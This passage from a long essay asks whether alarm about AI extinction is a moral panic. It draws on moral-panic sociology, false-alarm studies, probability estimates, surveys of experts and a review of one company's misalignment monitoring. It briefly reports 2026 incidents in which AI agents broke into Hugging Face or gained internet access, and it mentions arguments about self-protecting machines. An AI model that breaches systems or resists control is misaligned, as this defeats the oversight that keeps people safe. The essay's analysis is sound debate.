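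The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) concluded that ministers had not lied, because they believed that the risk to humans was remote. They had been "preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction", and the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. The campaign also affected the precautions that the government took in case BSE could kill people. The government did not tell the public, or the people enforcing the precautions, that this was possible, and many of those responsible carried out the measures less rigorously because they did not believe in the danger. This is the best evidence for taking dismissed warnings seriously, since the fear of a panic helped to weaken the protection.

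After 1996, some scientists feared tens of thousands of deaths or more, but the total has stayed below 200. The ban on offal probably prevented some deaths, but nobody knows how many. BSE can therefore be cited both as a dismissed warning that came true and as an exaggerated scare. Cohen considered it a panic, though not a moral one, because he thought the dispute was mainly about technical risk.

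### Counting false alarms

BSE shows that officials can be wrong to dismiss an alarm, but one case can't show how often they are. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that did not exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, and for more than a quarter of them they cite a single work, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*.

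They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and later research gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the suspected risk was absent. Four of the 88 passed. Their full list divides as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
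| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

About a third of the supposed false alarms turned out to be real dangers, even though the selection of cases should have favoured the sceptics. Most of the cases came from writers who were trying to show that society overreacts.

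But the other 84 alarms were not all justified. Large studies found no link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, and the scare led many British parents to refuse it. Hansen and Tickner did not count this as a false alarm, because no government had restricted the vaccine. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that they had also been too quick to call risks real. He accused them of treating doubtful statistical associations as proof of cause, and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. He argued that such criteria could make even a non-existent risk look real, which might be why Hansen and Tickner found so few false alarms.

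Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a less biased sample. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book of the same name, he took 31 alarms from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher had collected because they were controversial, whether or not they had proved true. With another generation of evidence, Mazur judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings based on ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government agents or citizen groups. Hyped warnings were as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage.

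Acting on a false alarm can also cause deaths. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu that resembled the strain of 1918, and one of them died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole American population. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of a pandemic were clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The pandemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was an over-reaction, given what scientists knew at the time.

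### What the record leaves out

Writers who list past panics usually start from the failures, because an alarm that proves right, such as the one about asbestos, is remembered as part of the history of public health rather than as a panic. Sociologists select their cases in a similar way. Cohen (2011), in *Whose side were we on?*, observed that moral panics can be good or bad but that the ones his colleagues study are "invariably bad". A list compiled this way will contain only failed warnings, however often warnings in general are right.

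Some predictions also fail because people act on them. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that on 1 January 2000 these programs would read "00" as 1900 and break down. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and the date passed with only minor faults. Many engineers say the repairs prevented a disaster. Sceptics reply that countries which did much less, such as Italy and Russia, also had little trouble. The engineers answer that these countries depended less on old software and benefited from corrections that suppliers had made for everyone. The bugs were real, but there is no way to test how much damage they would have done without the repairs.

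Lewis's famine example raises the same difficulty. High-yielding wheat and rice spread in the 1960s and helped prevent the predicted famines. But plant breeders had begun the work on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, so the warnings of the 1960s deserve at most part of the credit.

Extinction warnings raise a further problem. Anyone who reviews the record of these warnings belongs to a species that has survived, so they will find none that came true, whether the past dangers were large or small. Philosophers disagree about how much our survival reveals about those dangers, but the lack of a fulfilled warning is weaker evidence here than it would be for famine, where survivors could have recorded one. This does not support any particular extinction warning, because the same reasoning applies to every prediction of extinction, however implausible.

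Lists of vindicated warnings are just as selective. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's series contained only dangers that authorities had failed to act on. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. Someone who read only that volume might conclude that every warning comes true. People who cite BSE to answer the charge of panic have likewise picked a case that ended badly, when they could have picked swine flu. BSE is only a reason not to take official reassurance on trust. What happened to people who ate infected beef has no bearing on whether an AI system could escape human control.

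### A worked example

Past alarms can still supply a starting estimate, which evidence about the particular danger then raises or lowers. Suppose that 1 in 100 alarms of a certain kind is true, an illustrative figure that nobody has measured for AI. Out of 10,000 such alarms, 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Researchers then find a certain piece of evidence in 80 per cent of the true cases and 20 per cent of the false ones, which makes 80 true alarms and 1,980 false ones. Just under 4 in 100 of these 2,060 alarms are true. The evidence has almost quadrupled the chance that an alarm is true, but the alarm is still probably false.

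The result depends heavily on the starting probability. The same evidence would raise a starting probability of 58 per cent, the share of valid alarms in Mazur's sample, to about 85 per cent. Lewis would presumably start far below 1 in 100. No rule determines which past alarms AI extinction warnings should be compared with, but Mazur's alarms were about threats to health, which doctors can usually check by studying patients. A prediction that everyone will die is much more extreme, so it seems reasonable to start lower.

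Further evidence can overcome a low start. If the chance starts at 1 in 100, a second piece of equally strong evidence would raise it to about 14 per cent, a third to 39 and a fourth to 72. Evidence that is four times as likely if there is no danger as if there is would cut the original 1 in 100 to about 1 in 400. The pieces have to be independent. Ten researchers who learned the same argument from the same book provide little more evidence than one of them would. Anyone who wants to move far from the starting point in either direction has to name observations of AI systems that would be more likely if the danger were real, or more likely if it were not, and estimate how much more likely.

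## Tests for telling panic from justified concern

Disproportionality is the most important of the five elements, but sociologists have never agreed on how to establish it. *Rethinking the Problem of Disproportion* (2024) calls it the greatest conceptual challenge in half a century of moral panic studies. Critics have long complained that scholars judge disproportionality by their own values rather than by evidence.

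### Comparing the reaction with the danger

In his 2002 introduction, Cohen asked how anyone could weigh a reaction against the condition that provoked it. No common unit measures both how intense, long or widespread a reaction is and how much the condition injures or offends people. He still thought the comparison possible in many cases, and gave a hypothetical example about asylum seekers in Britain. Suppose researchers know how many applicants lied about their risk of persecution, and that officials believed about a fifth of those who lied, so about 200 false claims succeeded each year. A newspaper that describes the country as "flooded with bogus asylum seekers" is then exaggerating, and readers can accept this whatever they think about immigration.

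The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington argued in 1986 that writers on moral panics had no standard for a proportionate reaction, so they could not tell a panic from a sober appraisal of a worsening problem. He was criticising Hall and his colleagues' work on mugging, and he thought they had also misread the crime figures by confusing the rate of an increase with its size. If robberies rise from 100 to 150 and then to 210, for example, the percentage increase falls from 50 to 40, but the number of additional robberies grows from 50 to 60. Someone who looks only at the percentages will think the problem is easing.

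Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, replied that such critics contradict themselves. They say that nobody can compare concern with harm, but they make that comparison when they call the concern a reasonable response to the harm. His test case was LSD. In 1966 the chairman of a New Jersey drug commission called it more dangerous than the Vietnam War. A year later *Science* published a weak study linking LSD to chromosome damage, and the news spread across the country. A detailed refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention. Alcohol, which does harm unborn children, caused no comparable outcry at the time. Goode's reply is a sound objection to anyone who holds both positions, but it does not supply the standard that Waddington wanted.

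Sociologists look for several signs of exaggeration rather than applying a single standard. Critcher lists two from Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first edition: campaigners inflate or invent statistics, and they deny that other activities do as much harm or more. The second edition, Goode and Ben-Yehuda's *Moral Panics* (2009), illustrates the first sign with a law the United States Congress passed in 2000, which stated that traffickers brought 50,000 women and children into the country each year. The government then paid organisations to look for victims. One group in Dallas spent a year alerting hospitals, police stations and shelters, and found three victims. For the second sign, Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite the sociologist Barry Glassner's comparison of "road rage", which killed a couple of dozen American motorists a year, with drink-driving, which killed about 16,000 people and worried the public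 less. A further sign is alarm that grows when the harm does not. A dozen states passed laws against "sexual psychopaths" between 1937 and 1950, and the fear did not follow a rise in sex crimes in any of them.

Goode also sees clues to panic when people describe the threat as a "plague" or a "scourge", treat its rarest outcome as typical, or propose laws that suspend ordinary constitutional protections.

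These signs are much less useful for AI extinction warnings. Investigators could check claims about trafficking by counting victims, but there is no such count to check a forecast of extinction against. Calling LSD a threat to the nation was hyperbole, but the AI warning is literally about extinction, so the word would appear whether the warning was true or false. Comparing the threat with other harms is no easier, because extinction would be worse than any of them and the dispute is over how likely it is. The object of the alarm also changed as the alarm grew. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and the outcry of September 2026 came two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

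Garland notes that disputes over proportion are hard to settle because they usually concern a potential threat as well as actual conduct. He also separates the size of a danger, which is a factual question even when the facts are hard to get, from the moral question of how people should respond. Two people could agree that AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and still disagree about how much medical progress to give up to reduce that chance.

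### Putting a number on extinction

One way to compare an unlikely disaster with a familiar harm is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. If there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is 8 million, slightly more than the reported toll of Covid-19. On this reasoning, a government that would work hard to prevent another such pandemic should take a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction about as seriously, even though by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies.

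The same calculation can justify almost anything. Someone who also counts people not yet born could replace the 8 billion with 10 trillion, and a one-in-a-million chance would then mean 10 million expected deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in 2009 with a story called "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back a huge reward the next day. However little Pascal trusts him, the mugger can make the offer attractive by promising more. Tiny probabilities can also count against delaying AI, because a delay might postpone a treatment or a defence against some other catastrophe. The calculation is worth doing only if there is a separate reason to think the probability is not tiny.

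Surveys give some idea of what specialists believe. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question gave humans' inability to control the AI as the cause, the median was 10 per cent. An outcome cannot be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording affected the answers. The survey also predates the systems that alarmed people in 2026.

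The Forecasting Research Institute found a wider spread in a tournament it ran in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting shorter-term events, put it at 0.38 per cent. The two groups spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, but barely changed each other's minds. Hubinger's own estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is over 25 times the superforecasters' figure, even though theirs covers a period nearly eight times as long.

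These numbers are judgements, and the same mistake could affect all of them. But even a probability of 0.38 per cent implies about 30 million expected deaths. A critic who calls the alarm disproportionate must therefore argue that the true probability is far lower than the superforecasters thought, or that nobody should base policy on such numbers. Marcus and Ball come closer to the second position, which is respectable, but it means they cannot say how far the alarm exceeds the danger.

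### What an outside review found

The evidence about existing AI systems is better. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct. Its main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and it gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

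The reason the risk is low matters because good safeguards might also protect people from the next model, while a model's weakness offers no reassurance about more capable ones. METR also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

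The review is therefore evidence against any headline suggesting that today's chatbots are about to kill everyone. It does not contradict Hubinger, because he also considers current models low-risk and is worried about later ones. It does not show that he is right either, since METR examined one company's models at one time, and the behavior of a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is little guide to how a stronger one would behave.

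### Words and deeds

The reaction is easier to measure than the danger if one separates what people said from what they did. The language of September 2026 was extreme, but the measures that followed were mostly mild. On 29 September, AI companies and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

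OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training in August, according to Axios. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and new controls, such as a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

Anthropic went slightly further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly dangerous AI might arrive, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

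None of these measures resembles the suspension of constitutional protections on Goode's list. A few days' postponement looks small compared with even a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. A critic could reply that the companies would do far more if they believed the warnings, but a company might also do little about a danger it believes in if it fears its rivals will carry on without it. Still, the extravagant public debate has not yet produced extreme policies.

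### Sudden alarm and divided opinion

Cohen described a panic as "a splutter of rage which burns itself out", and considered a permanent moral panic a contradiction in terms. Press coverage of AI extinction fits this description fairly well, with bursts in the spring of 2023 and the autumn of 2026. The belief behind the coverage fits it less well, because people have developed and repeated the argument for six decades, mostly without an audience. Cohen also distinguished "noisy" from "quiet" constructions of a social problem. A noisy construction often starts with one sensational case, while professionals and experts carry out a quiet one inside their organisations, away from the media. Warnings about AI were a quiet construction for most of their history and became a noisy one when Coxon resigned.

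Volatility is also a test that people can apply only afterwards. Nobody in December 2026 knows whether the latest burst of concern will fade, and fading would not prove that the fear was groundless. Critcher writes that a panic may decline because a more novel problem displaces the old one, a new law seems to settle the matter, control measures reduce the problem, or opponents discredit the people who raised the alarm. Only the last gives any reason to think that the alarm was false, and opponents can discredit a person without refuting the warning.

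Consensus is also a weak test because, as Hier objects, definitions of moral panic don't specify how much of society has to be alarmed. Goode and Ben-Yehuda accept that most panics grip some sectors of society and bewilder others. The alarm over AI extinction would pass a standard this loose, as almost any alarm would, but it would fail a stricter one because specialists' estimates differ widely and politicians are divided. Von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning, for example, while Newsom vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks.

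Garland thinks such disagreement has become normal. In the early 1960s, a fairly cohesive establishment and a small number of news outlets could seem to speak for a whole society. Since then, alternative media and rival experts have multiplied, and a moral panic may become a "culture war", in which groups of more equal strength fight over whose way of life is better. The AI dispute is partly a conflict of this kind, but it also involves a factual question that no shift in social status could answer. If nearly all AI researchers came to share Hubinger's view, the case would better fit the definition of a panic, but outsiders would also have more reason to believe that the danger was real.

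### Who is the folk devil?

Goode finds it difficult to imagine a moral panic without a folk devil. He points out that nobody causes a flood or an earthquake by being wicked. Cohen adds that a successful panic needs a "suitable enemy", someone easy to denounce who has little power and preferably no access to the media.

AI systems fit the role of folk devil poorly, even though they are the most obvious candidate. Folk devils also show people how not to live, and a superintelligent computer doesn't do this because it isn't something a person could become.

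AI executives, at least, are people, and Coxon's charge that their companies were "gambling with our lives" was hostile. Scholars disagree about whether people this powerful can be folk devils. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, describes a disagreement about the bankers whom the public blamed for the 2008 financial crisis. Chris Jenks thought bankers had become folk devils, and Cohen made a similar suggestion about corporate criminals. Critcher answered that bankers were too deeply embedded in the established order for anyone to keep them in that role. AI executives, who sign accords with the president, are in much the same position.

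That leaves the "doomers", as opponents call people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. They have less power than the executives, and Coxon attracted a lot of abuse. But if they are the folk devils, the panic is about them rather than about AI, and the critics who attack them are the moral entrepreneurs.

A panic might also occur without a folk devil. David and colleagues discuss Ragnar Lundström's research on newspaper stories about benefit fraud. British papers focused on individual cheats, while Swedish papers wrote about institutions and the cost to the state, sometimes in intense waves. AI extinction alarm could be a panic of this kind. However, a fear without folk devils is closer to a technology panic than to what Cohen saw at Clacton.

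### Moral threat or technical hazard

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that a different kind of alarm was replacing the traditional moral panic. He took the term "risk society" from Ulrich Beck, who used it for societies preoccupied with the hazards their own technology creates. According to Garland, Ungar held that moral panics usually concern the moral failings of dispossessed groups, while in risk-society disputes interest groups argue over scientific claims that are hard to resolve. Critcher adds that Ungar saw the newer anxieties as global, often driven from below, and without definitive solutions.

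AI extinction warnings fit most of this description. The supposed danger is worldwide, the science is unsettled and there is no agreed remedy. The main exception is that much of the alarm has come from inside AI companies rather than from below. Cohen excluded BSE from moral panics because people were arguing mainly about a technical risk, and the same reasoning would seem to exclude AI.

But Cohen also said the distinction would break down if people came to see a risk as primarily a moral matter and blamed someone for irresponsibly taking it. Coxon's accusation of gambling does this. Cohen also observed that when methods of assessing a risk give conflicting results, the argument tends to move from the danger to the character of those who describe it, and to whether they have any right to speak. The attacks on Coxon's reputation followed this pattern.

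Garland's two additions to the checklist, moral soul-searching and the belief that the offence is a symptom of something worse, give a mixed result. Some of the public argument treats AI as a symptom of corporate recklessness, but the technical case for worry does not need that belief. The strength of Omohundro's argument about self-protecting machines, for example, does not depend on whether a society is content with its morals.

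### Using the label

People in the middle of a moral panic rarely call it one. Garland points out that outsiders apply the term to others, and that doing so is somewhat aggressive because it implies those people have lost their sense of proportion. He thinks this creates an "ethics of attribution", meaning that analysts should sometimes hesitate before using the term.

Garland's example is the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he thought clearly seemed to meet the criteria. Six months later, a journalist interviewed several leading scholars of moral panics, and all of them deliberately avoided the term. Garland gives two reasons: nobody yet knew how likely further attacks were, and the scholars did not want to sound sceptical in front of people who were grieving. After about six years, when emotions had cooled, books and articles began to call the reaction a moral panic.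 AI extinction has no victims to mourn, so critics have little reason to hold back out of tact. Garland's first reason still applies fully, because nobody knows how large the AI threat is.

Calling a concern a moral panic can also become a form of denial. Garland places panic, an excessive reaction, and denial, a failure to react, at opposite ends of one scale. He notes that sociologists have no developed concept of the appropriate response in between, although anyone who speaks of over-reaction must have some idea of it. A critic of AI alarm can avoid the charge of denial by saying how likely extinction is, what precautions would suit a risk of that size, and what evidence would change the critic's mind. Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown, and he set out to show the same about child pornography on the internet. He found instead that the problem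 was real and much worse than he had assumed, and he published that conclusion.

Criminologists have already argued over whether concern about crime was panic or justified. Garland recounts that in the 1970s many of them used the idea of moral panic to dismiss claims that crime was rising, while recorded crime kept rising. By the end of the decade, a group of left-wing criminologists had rejected this habit and urged their colleagues to "take crime seriously". Their leader, Jock Young, may have been the first person to use the phrase "moral panic" in print.
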